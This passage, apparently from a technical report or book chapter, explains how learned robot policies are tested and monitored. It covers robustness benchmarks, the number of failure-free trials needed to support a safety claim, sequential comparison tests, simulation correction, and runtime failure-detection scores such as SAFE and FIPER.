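Every test needs an oracle, the software engineering term for a way of deciding whether the output was right. Goodloe argues in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that oracles are very difficult to create when the only specification is a set of examples. The exceptions are tasks that engineers already know how to program conventionally, such as aircraft collision avoidance, because the engineers can state what the network should do.

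People can label the test images for a perception component by hand, though this is slow. A policy that reaches for a vial is harder to judge, because a movement that differs from the demonstration may be just as good. Researchers therefore usually score only whole runs. A run counts as a success if the vial ends up in the rack, even if the gripper almost crushed it.

When it is hard to judge whether a single output is correct, testers can compare two outputs instead. If a tester dims the lamp or rewords the instruction, the robot should still complete the task. Such tests catch inconsistent behaviour, but a policy whose actions do not depend on its instructions will pass every rewording test.

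### How one error spreads through a run

Each movement changes the policy's next input, so one error can lead to others.

Suppose a policy gives one bad command in 1,000 as long as the arm is in positions like those in the demonstrations, and a run lasts 400 commands, or 20 seconds. If the arm recovered from each mistake at once, a run would contain 0.4 bad commands on average. Suppose instead that the first mistake takes the arm somewhere no demonstration covered, and every later command is bad too. Then 33 percent of runs go wrong (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰), with an average of about 70 bad commands per run. For small error rates, this average grows with the square of the run's length. The policy would still score 99.9 percent in a test on recorded demonstrations, because the test only uses images from places where the demonstrator went.

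Real policies recover from some mistakes, so this is the pessimistic end of the range. But *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that even minor deviations in movement, from a badly calibrated motor or a delayed actuator, cause large failures later in the run for its baseline policies. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that a failed attempt can break something or leave the robot unable to carry out the rest of its plan. Dropping a vial is one example.

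### What happens when the scene changes

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured how ten policies cope with conditions they were not trained on. They started from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which many policies score above 90 percent, and changed one kind of condition at a time. Results for four of the policies, in percent of successful runs:

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved | Instruction reworded |
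|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Changing the arm's starting pose puts it in states missing from the training data, and π0 then fails in 93 percent of runs. Moving the camera reduces success by a comparable amount, which matters in a workshop where somebody may knock a tripod. When the main camera was moved, a second camera on the wrist raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 16.8 to 59.7 percent.

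OpenVLA-OFT seems to handle reworded instructions well because it largely ignores instructions. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in view, success fell almost to zero, and policies tended to carry out the original task. A laboratory robot with this fault would fetch the usual reagent whatever the chemist asked for.

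Newer policies do better in the worst case. None of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested scored above 38 percent under the change that hurt it most. *Leap-VLA* (2026) presents a policy whose two lowest category scores on the same benchmark were 53.5 percent under extreme lighting and 55.6 percent with unseen table textures. When the instruction changes, this policy often reverts to the task it was trained on.

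### Tests after retraining

When programmers change one module of an ordinary program, they rerun the regression tests for that module and whatever depends on it. The other test results remain valid because the rest of the code is the same. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so no earlier result carries over automatically. If a laboratory adds 50 demonstrations with brown glass vials, training adjusts weights that the policy also uses to grasp clear vials. Gao and colleagues therefore say that new weights need validation before release, and they treat the retention of earlier abilities as an open problem.

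Repeating the old tests may not reveal the damage. Fei and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together. It scored 97.6 percent on unchanged scenes, slightly above the standard version's 97.1 percent. It failed in 16.4 percent of runs with changed backgrounds, compared with 7.6 percent for the standard version, although it coped better with changed lighting. An engineer who ran only the usual test before replacing the standard version would see a small improvement and miss that failures with changed backgrounds had more than doubled.

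An average can hide new failures even on an unchanged test set. If the old policy fails 50 of 1,000 tests and the new one fails 40, the old policy might have passed all 40 of those. Engineers therefore need to compare the results test by test. Kim and colleagues suggest keeping inputs close to a decision boundary in the suite, because regressions may appear there first.

### What the tests do find

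Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, is more optimistic in *We know how to build smarter robots* (2026). Kolhar thinks conventional test methods work reasonably well for robots trained by imitation, if testers deliberately probe conditions outside the training data. In Kolhar's view, listing test cases fails only for robots that learn by trial and error, because their range of behaviour is too large to enumerate.

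The National Academies committee recommends organising such tests by scenario. Engineers divide the robot's working conditions into a catalogue, with entries such as "gloved hand, low light, part half covering the fingers", and set an accuracy target for each entry so that good results in common situations don't hide bad results in rare ones. The catalogue also gives testers something to cover other than units in a network. A separate team collects the test data. The committee also suggests altering image backgrounds to expose shortcuts like the snow, and using optimisation to generate attacks automatically. Some evidence suggests that a direct search of this kind guides testing better than coverage does. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) recounts an earlier study in which direct search uncovered more defects.

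Simulation makes large test campaigns practical. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) built 28 simulated tasks with 19 kinds of change, and they can do 200 runs for each combination in under half a day. They repeated five tasks on a real arm under seven conditions, with 20 trials each, to see whether the results carry over to hardware. Simulation explained only about half of the variation in the absolute success rate. It was better at predicting how much of its normal success rate the policy kept after a change, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show which changes deserve attention, but much too coarse to support a claim about rare accidents. The check covered a single policy, and the simulator leaves out soft objects and uncertain friction, both of which matter in surgery.

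Developers can also use training to reduce the weaknesses they find. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a real robot working with an unfamiliar camera position placed headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 runs. A training method aimed at this weakness raised the number of successful runs to 14, and the improved policy closed a laptop lid in all 30 runs.

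These methods clearly find faults, and a developer who skips them is being careless. Like tests on ordinary software, they cannot show that no faults remain. But conventional testers can justify stopping once every requirement has a test and the tests have shown the effect of every condition. Testers of learned components have no such stopping point, because a scenario catalogue contains only what somebody thought of, and the committee notes that nobody can check before deployment whether the novelties in the test set resemble those the robot will meet. Developers therefore have to rely on counting runs, and the number they need depends on how rare a failure they want to rule out.

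## How many trials and hours a safety claim needs

Engineers can work out what a streak of successful runs proves from one equation. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long streak is unlikely if p is large, so engineers conventionally rule out every p that would produce the streak less than 5 percent of the time. The largest failure rate they cannot rule out satisfies

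(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

| Successes in a row | Failure rate still possible, at 95 percent confidence | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials of a demonstration could still have a failure rate as high as 13.9 percent. At that rate, a laboratory arm that moves 50 vials a day would drop about seven of them. By the same reasoning, the wheeled robot that Corsi, Kim and Fox ran 18 times without a collision could collide in up to 15.3 percent of trials.

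To show a failure rate below 1 percent, engineers need 299 runs with no failures or 473 runs with at most one. They have to set the number of allowed failures before they start. If they restart the count after every failure and stop at the first streak of 299 successes, almost any policy will pass eventually.

### From runs to hours

For machines that work continuously, standards set limits in failures per hour. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 0.05 at t ≈ 3/λ. Performance level d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so demonstrating it with 95 percent confidence by testing alone takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A single robot working day and night would need about 342 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same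 number of hours, and 4.6 million for 99 percent confidence.

A manufacturer running a thousand identical arms around the clock could collect 3 million hours in 125 days, but during that time people would be working beside arms that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

Testers can save time when a safety function acts only occasionally. If someone approaches a robot arm once an hour, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one missed stop per million approaches. Testers can stage an approach every minute, but three million approaches would still take nearly six years. A computer could run the detector on three million recorded approaches within days, but someone would first have to record and label them all.

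### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that feasible testing cannot demonstrate the low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Their main example was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, which implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one test machine and 114 years with ten thousand.

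Developers could instead test a program, repair each fault, test again, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate to predict when it will reach the target. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the predicted wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Retraining a network on its own failures is a similar cycle, and each round may also introduce new faults.

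Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each program errs independently with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per input, two or more err together on about 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. At one input per second, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers could feasibly test each program to the required error rate of 10⁻⁶.

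This calculation depends entirely on the assumption that failures are independent. Without that assumption, the failure probability could be anywhere between zero and about 1 percent per hour, according to Butler and Finelli. The assumption is reasonable for electronic parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies, because they fail for separate physical reasons. Software faults come from human reasoning, and there is no comparable argument that two programmers will not make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

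Engineers cannot determine whether the versions fail independently by measuring joint failures, because joint failures are as rare as the system failure the engineers want to rule out. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, joint failures would occur about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would most likely show none.

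Independence is probably even harder to justify for learned components. Two networks trained on the same images may well both miss a kneeling worker if those images contained none. Pairing a camera with a laser scanner is better because the scanner measures distance and does not need to recognise a person, though steam could blind both.

Butler and Finelli's argument is strongest for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they call ultrareliability. Performance level e falls in this range. Level d falls in what they call moderate reliability, where a large fleet could in principle supply the evidence. For the lowest rates, they saw no option but to relax the requirement or give up on demonstrating it by experiment.

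### What robot laboratories do now

Robot laboratories run far fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 learning methods for robots with fingered hands. Of the 89 papers that report experiments on a real robot, 19 don't give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is 10 and the median is 15.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, reports an unusually thorough test of whether it helps to train a policy on many tasks before specialising it in one. The team trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which included more than 500 of the team's own tasks, then trained it further on each test task. They compared the results with those of policies trained only on the test task. The evaluation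 took nearly 2,700 runs on real robots. About 1,800 of these underlie the published results, and others came from earlier iterations.

Each policy attempted each real task 50 times under each condition. Before a run, the operator arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image. All the competing policies then attempted the task from that arrangement in random order, without the operator knowing which one was controlling the robot. This prevented the operator's expectations from affecting the scores and stopped changes such as fading daylight from favouring one policy. Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of the runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 percent of cases.

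Averaged over tasks, the broadly trained policies succeeded more often than the single-task ones, under both normal and changed conditions. Differences on individual tasks were harder to establish. The team tested five long tasks that were missing from the first stage of training, such as slicing an apple and installing a bike rotor. With 50 runs per policy, they found a statistically clear difference in success rate on only two of the five. Broad training also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. A broadly trained policy given 15 percent of the demonstrations for laying a breakfast table outperformed a single-task policy given all of them.

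The team was comparing policies, not assessing their safety, and deliberately chose tasks hard enough to give success rates near 50 percent. Still, the study's size shows how far even a large test campaign is from supporting a safety claim. If one policy had completed all 1,800 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 600 runs. If each run takes a minute, that is 0.1 failures per hour, or 100,000 times the limit for level d.

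### Telling two policies apart

A comparison needs many runs because chance affects both results. A standard formula for the number of runs per policy is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The factor 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. To tell 60 from 70 percent success, developers need about 356 runs of each policy. To tell 50 from 70 percent, they need 93.

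Differences that matter for safety are usually smaller. If a new version cuts the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, developers need about 4,700 runs of each version to show the improvement. With 50 runs of each, they would most likely see at most one failure per version.

Developers can save some runs by starting both policies from matched arrangements, as the Toyota team did. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to tell a 50 percent success rate from a 70 percent one if the policies get different results on 30 percent of the arrangements. That is 114 runs in total, compared with 186 without matching.

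### Stopping early and giving partial credit

An evaluator who has planned 50 runs per policy may see a clear winner after 15. With an ordinary test it would be wrong to stop there, because somebody who checks the result after every run has many chances to be misled by a lucky streak. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a test that stays valid however often the evaluator looks. It keeps a running number X, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one by each policy, the evaluator multiplies X by

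1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier results only. The evaluator declares the new policy better once X reaches 20.

X behaves like the money of a gambler who bets on the new policy. If that policy is no better than the old one, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum is at most one in 20 (Ville's inequality). With ξ = 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row end the test.

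The scores do not have to be 0 or 1. The Toyota team had also recorded which intermediate steps each run completed, such as grasping the apple, and Snyder and colleagues used these records to give partial credit. A run that nearly succeeds then counts for more than one in which the robot does nothing. They replayed the Toyota results to see how many runs the evaluators would have needed:

| Comparisons | Planned runs | Stopping early, pass or fail | Stopping early, partial credit |
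|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks on real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Five tasks in simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

The pass-or-fail column uses STEP, an earlier sequential test that is slightly more efficient for these results. On real robots, early stopping saved 25 percent of the runs, and partial credit raised the saving to 43 percent. An older method for graded scores needed slightly fewer runs on the real robots, 260. The savings came from tasks on which one policy was much better. Three of the five real-robot comparisons used all their runs without reaching a decision when scored as pass or fail. With partial credit, the apple-slicing comparison ended after 29 runs per policy.

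Early stopping lets testers abandon a bad policy sooner, but it does not shorten a failure-free demonstration. Under any test, a failure-free streak can rule out a 1 percent failure rate only if a policy with that rate would produce the streak at most 5 percent of the time, which again requires 299 successes. Partial credit can be misleading for safety, because a policy that carries a vial through seven of eight steps and then drops it scores 0.875.

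### Correcting simulation with real trials

Simulated runs are cheap but may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct them with a small number of real ones. They run a policy in simulation under many conditions and repeat a random selection of these on the real robot. Their estimate of the real score is

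average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials.

If the simulated runs average 80 percent and the real robot scores 10 points lower in the paired trials, the estimate is 70 percent. The method also gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both averages.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They measured how well one policy, which had learned to put a tomato on a plate, handled the other objects. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90 percent confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. They estimate that reaching this precision took over 25 percent fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed. For the larger policy π0, the reduction was just over 20 percent. Adding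 simulated runs helps only up to a point, because the size of the correction remains uncertain and only real trials can reduce that uncertainty.

Simulation saves nothing when the difference between real and simulated scores varies as much as the real scores do. The variance of that difference is

Var(real − simulated) = Var(real) + Var(simulated) − 2 Cov(real, simulated).

The variance of the difference between real and simulated scores is smaller than Var(real) only if their covariance exceeds half the variance of the simulated scores. If the real and simulated scores have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

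Badithela and colleagues ran into this limit with π0. Across four starting positions, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59. When they left out the hardest position, it fell to about −0.05 and the simulated runs no longer helped. The simulator apparently predicted the difficulty of that position, but not the smaller differences among the other three.

The method helps little with rare accidents. If the simulator missed no accidents in 60 paired trials, it might still miss accidents in up to 4.9 percent of runs, by the same bound that applies to any other streak of trials without a failure.

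### What weakens the figures

All these calculations assume independent runs, but factory robots rarely start each job afresh. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark from the company Holiday Robotics, does not reset the scene between jobs, so a badly placed part can interfere with the next job. Its developers warn that counting such jobs as independent understates the uncertainty, and they treat a whole session as one observation.

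Suppose an arm completes 3,000 jobs over 30 shifts without a failure. If the jobs are independent, the failure rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if success depends entirely on how the camera was set up for that shift, all the jobs in a shift succeed or fail together. The test then amounts to 30 trials, and at the same confidence level, up to about 9.5 percent of shifts could fail. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes.

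The robot must also meet the same mix of situations in use as in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two mixes be identical, "not merely similar". In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the operating records but sometimes occurs in the new installation, the software will fail there despite its perfect history. In another example, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

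Strictly applied, the requirement would disqualify nearly every robot, since no two working days produce the same camera images. In practice, engineers have to argue that the remaining differences do not matter. This is difficult for learned policies, which often failed in tests by Fei and colleagues when only the camera had moved. Even a change in the proportions of the same objects can alter the failure rate. An arm that drops one in ten brown vials but no clear ones fails in 0.1 percent of runs when 1 percent of the vials are brown, and in 5 percent when half are.

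Ladkin and Littlewood also require that testers detect every failure. The Toyota reviewers disagreed with 2.3 percent of the recorded results, so anyone claiming one failure in a thousand runs would need more reliable scoring.

Software updates that retrain the policy reset the count to zero. Suppose the manufacturer with a thousand arms issues one every month. Each version would collect about 730,000 hours, which even with no failures supports a bound of only 4 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, short of level d. The old record may still be relevant after a small update, but there is no simple rule for how much weight to give it.

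### Failed tasks and dangerous failures

A success rate based only on where objects end up is a poor measure of danger. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated run that counted as a success although the robot had dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake. The benchmark therefore also records wrong grasps and unintended collisions. *HolidayFactory 1.0* acknowledges a similar gap in its own scoring, since a part dropped into a fixture can meet the same success criterion as one placed gently. It suggests measuring impacts and peak pressure, though the harmful level depends on the material.

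Conversely, many failed tasks are harmless. In the Toyota simulations, one policy left the robot in its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts to turn a cup upside down. Safety functions can also fail harmlessly. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a chemical reactor whose faulty sensor reports a temperature spike. If the emergency cooling then fails to start, it does no harm because the reactor was not overheating.

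Testers therefore have to define and count dangerous events separately from failed tasks. Dangerous events are rarer, so measuring their rate takes more runs. Suppose a policy fails in 5 percent of runs and one failure in a hundred is dangerous, so that one run in 2,000 has a dangerous event. Showing that the rate is no higher takes about 6,000 runs without such an event. At one run a minute, the policy would still cause 0.03 dangerous events per hour, 30,000 times the limit for level d.

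Engineers can reduce the testing to a practical amount by adding a separate protective stop. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement less than once in 100 hours, and the stop misses fewer than one such movement in 10,000. Together these give fewer than 10⁻⁶ unprotected dangerous movements per hour. Testers could support the first figure with 300 hours free of dangerous movements, and the second with 30,000 staged dangerous movements if the stop catches them all. At one a minute, the staged tests would take about three weeks. But the staged movements have to resemble the ones the policy will make in use. If glare both causes the policy's error and blinds the sensor that triggers the stop, tests staged in good light will not reveal this shared failure, and multiplying the two rates repeats the independence assumption that Butler and Finelli warned against.

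## Scores that estimate whether a policy is failing

A laser scanner can trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close, but no comparable sensor detects that a grasp is about to slip or that an arm is reaching for the wrong vial. To catch such errors, researchers compute a failure score, a number that should rise during a run when the policy is failing or about to fail. The robot stops or calls for help once the score passes a threshold, which engineers usually set from the scores of successful runs.

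Researchers can compare scores without choosing a threshold by using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, and a score that ranks every failed run above every successful one gives 100 percent.

### Why a policy's own probability is a poor guide

Some policies, including OpenVLA, pick each part of a movement from a list of values, much as a language model picks a word, and assign a probability to every value on the list. A low probability can be a sign of failure, but it can also mean that several movements would work. If half the demonstrators gripped a vial from the left and half from the right, a well-trained policy gives each grip about 50 percent, and both succeed. A high probability doesn't guarantee success either, because the probabilities add up to one however unfamiliar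 the image is. If the rack always stood on the left in training, the policy may still give 99 percent to a movement to the left after somebody has moved the rack.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) turned these probabilities into failure scores in four ways. Their average AUC on held-out tasks was only 54 to 62 percent. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. With OpenVLA on unseen tasks, the probability scores got 49 to 53 percent; guessing gives 50.

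Many newer policies produce no such probability, as Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. π0.5, for example, starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement, without calculating how probable that movement was. *CalVLA* (2026) tries to correct the policy's confidence by training it on whether runs succeeded.

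### Disagreement among separately trained copies

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a policy's uncertainty that comes from a lack of relevant training data. Engineers have long estimated it by training several copies of the policy on the same demonstrations, starting from different random weights. The copies learn to agree where the demonstrations make the right action clear, but they may disagree elsewhere. Suppose three copies tell a gripper to move 9, 10 and 11 millimetres towards a familiar vial, but −5, 10 and 25 millimetres towards an unfamiliar one. The standard deviation of their commands, which serves as the failure score, rises from 1 to 15 millimetres. Researchers have built such ensembles for chemistry and suturing robots.

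Developers have to train, store and run every copy. The copies also often end up similar, and can then all make the same mistake.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compared a two-copy ensemble with scores that need only one policy. They used ten simulated household tasks and scored only the starting scene of each run. Scoring 500 scenes took 38.8 minutes of processor time with the ensemble and 0.8 minutes with the fastest single-policy score. Both ranked the tasks well by how often the policy succeeded, with rank correlations of 0.75 for the ensemble and 0.77 for the single-policy score, but ranking the tasks by their number of demonstrations gave 0.82. The scores apparently reflected which tasks the policy had been taught, which an engineer could look up.

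Telling good starting scenes from bad ones within a task was much harder. The ensemble's AUC was 55 percent, and the best single-policy score reached 61 percent. Part of the reason is that 44 percent of the variation in outcomes in these tests arose by chance between repeated runs from the same starting scene, which no score computed at the start can predict.

### Distance from the training data

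The single-policy scores of Keller and colleagues measure how far a scene lies from the scenes in the demonstrations. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a simple version of this idea. After training, they pass all the demonstrations through the policy once and record the values *f* in its last layer. From these they calculate the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the values normally vary together. During a run, the score is

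d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

known as the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures deviations in units of normal variation. If the values vary independently, one that normally varies by 0.1 and is now 0.5 from its average adds 25 to the score, while one that normally varies by 1 adds only 0.25 for the same deviation.

Random network distillation achieves a similar result with two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, so it always produces the same arbitrary output for a given image. Developers train the second to reproduce those outputs on images from successful runs. The two networks' outputs still match on similar images, but they differ on unfamiliar ones because the second network was not trained on anything like them. The size of this difference is the score.

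These scores work less well when the robot meets more variety. Lee and Har trained a real arm to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black one. Random network distillation did best of the five scores they compared, with an AUC of 94.8 percent over 50 runs. In their simulated tests, which covered many tasks and kinds of change, its AUC averaged 73.6 percent and fell as low as 54.2 percent. Park and colleagues found that with OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis distance had a balanced accuracy of 67.0 percent on tasks used to set up the detector and 51.3 percent on others.

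A distance score responds to unfamiliar inputs whether or not they make the policy fail. One of Keller and colleagues' scores uses only the instruction, and it perfectly separated strongly reworded instructions from the originals. An operator can see from this score which input is unfamiliar, but a policy may carry out a reworded instruction without difficulty.

### Inconsistency between successive plans

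Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again from a new image. The rest of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one, and the two should roughly match there if the policy is working well.

Seligmann and colleagues average the difference between the gripper positions in the two plans and divide it by the distance the gripper travels in the overlap. A 5-millimetre disagreement therefore counts for 0.5 in a delicate 10-millimetre movement and 0.05 in a 100-millimetre one. Because policies sometimes change plans for good reasons, the final score is 90 percent of its previous value plus 10 percent of the latest measurement, so only lasting inconsistency raises it much.

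An older method, STAC, samples many plans at each step and compares the whole distributions from one step to the next. In tests by Gu and colleagues, STAC with ten samples had an AUC of 85.3 percent on unseen tasks for the policy π0-FAST, but 47.9 percent for the closely related π0. Neither method can be used when a robot completes each plan before making the next, because the plans then don't overlap.

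Seligmann and colleagues' method raises an alarm if either the inconsistency score or the Mahalanobis distance is too high. They tested both scores on six real tasks with two policies, using about 80 runs per policy and task. The inconsistency score did well when the robot moved jerkily, while the distance tended to detect more failures in which the robot endlessly retried the same action. Together they add only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

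### Response to small perturbations

Lee and Har imitate an ensemble without training one. They take a weight matrix W of the finished policy and add a small random change,

W′ = W + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ,

where A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the layer and σ sets the strength. They make four altered versions of the policy in this way and keep each one fixed for the whole run. At every planning step, the original and the altered versions plan from the same image and the same starting noise, and the variance of their commands is the score. Only the original moves the robot. If the training data firmly determine the right movement, small changes to the weights should hardly matter.

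Over 6,000 simulated runs with changed scenes, the perturbation score had an average AUC of 86.6 percent. Running the unaltered policy five times with different starting noise gave 81.4 percent. Such resampling mainly measures the variety of movements the policy might produce, which is high whenever there are several good ways to do a task. With the black cup, the perturbation score reached 86.2 percent, second to random network distillation.

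Lee and Har describe the method as training-free, but its strength needs tuning. On the real arm, the AUC was 75 percent at σ = 0.1 and 40 percent, worse than guessing, at σ = 0.3. They chose σ from 30 runs, 10 of which had failed, so in practice the method requires a few failures.

### SAFE, a classifier on the policy's activations

Instead of designing a score by hand, developers can train one on runs labelled as successes or failures. Gu and colleagues noticed that when a vision-language-action model fails, the values in its last layer tend to drift into the same region whatever the task. Their detector, SAFE, is a network of one or two layers that takes these values, *e*, at each moment. The simpler version, SAFE-MLP, computes

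s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

where g is the small network and σ here is a function that squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes s_t towards its maximum, t, in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. People only have to label whole runs, without marking when the failure began. A second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network that carries a memory from one moment to the next.

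Gu and colleagues tested both detectors in four simulated settings, with OpenVLA, π0-FAST and two versions of π0. They trained the detectors on some tasks and tested them on others. For example, they held out three of the ten LIBERO tasks.

| Failure score | Average AUC, training tasks | Average AUC, unseen tasks | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability, four measures | 48.1 to 55.8 | 54.3 to 61.6 | 2 |
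| STAC, ten sampled plans | 63.5 | 65.1 | 3 |
| Random network distillation | 74.6 | 66.0 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 4 |
| Spread of ten sampled plans | 71.3 | 70.8 | 4 |
| Inconsistency, one plan at a time | 74.2 | 73.7 | 3 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 81.3 | 73.9 | 4 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 | 4 |
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 | 4 |

The probability measures apply only to OpenVLA and π0-FAST. SAFE-MLP averages 77.0 percent on unseen tasks in those two settings, so it keeps its large lead over the probability measures when compared on the same settings. Its lead over the nearest-example distance is smaller, about four points. Access to failed runs does not explain this lead, because Gu and colleagues also used those runs in the distance methods, subtracting the distance to failed runs from the distance to successful ones. With π0-FAST, however, several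 simpler scores beat SAFE-MLP's 80.4 percent.

On a real robot arm, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, and SAFE-MLP again came first. It adds less than a millisecond per planning step. They illustrate two of the real failures. In one, the alarm came after the robot had frozen, and in the other, after an object had slipped out of the gripper. An alarm after the slip would be too late if the object were a vial of a reagent that catches fire in air.

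An AUC of 78 percent means that in 22 of 100 pairs of one successful and one failed run, the successful run gets the worse score. The AUC may also partly reflect the length of the runs. A score that adds up over time tends to be higher for failed runs because they continue until the timeout. The FIPER paper, which presents a later detector, reports this problem in its tests of STAC.

Park and colleagues improved on SAFE by changing the training. SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal part before anything goes wrong. They trained their detector to put the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, and to keep the average score after the steepest rise above the average before it. This raised balanced accuracy from 77.5 to 83.4 percent on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, and from 79.7 to 91.4 percent on a real arm handling cubes.

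### FIPER, which needs no failed runs for training

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which combines random network distillation with a measure of how much the policy's plans vary. At each step, the policy generates a batch of plans from the same image. FIPER sorts the planned gripper positions into bins and calculates their entropy, which is low when most plans fall into a few bins. The researchers trained FIPER only on successful runs, using 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

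Entropy is a better score than variance for estimating whether a policy is failing. If half the policy's plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, the variance is large even though the policy is behaving sensibly. The entropy is only 1 bit, because the plans are split evenly between two bins. If the plans are scattered evenly over 16 neighbouring bins, the entropy is 4 bits, though the variance may be smaller.

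FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high. This is meant to avoid stopping the robot when the policy handles an unfamiliar image or hesitates briefly in a run that succeeds. Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 69 percent for the best of four earlier methods. It ranged from 66 percent for sorting blocks to 96 percent for pushing a chair. On average, the alarm came at 30 percent of the maximum run length.

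The rule for combining the two scores matters a great deal:

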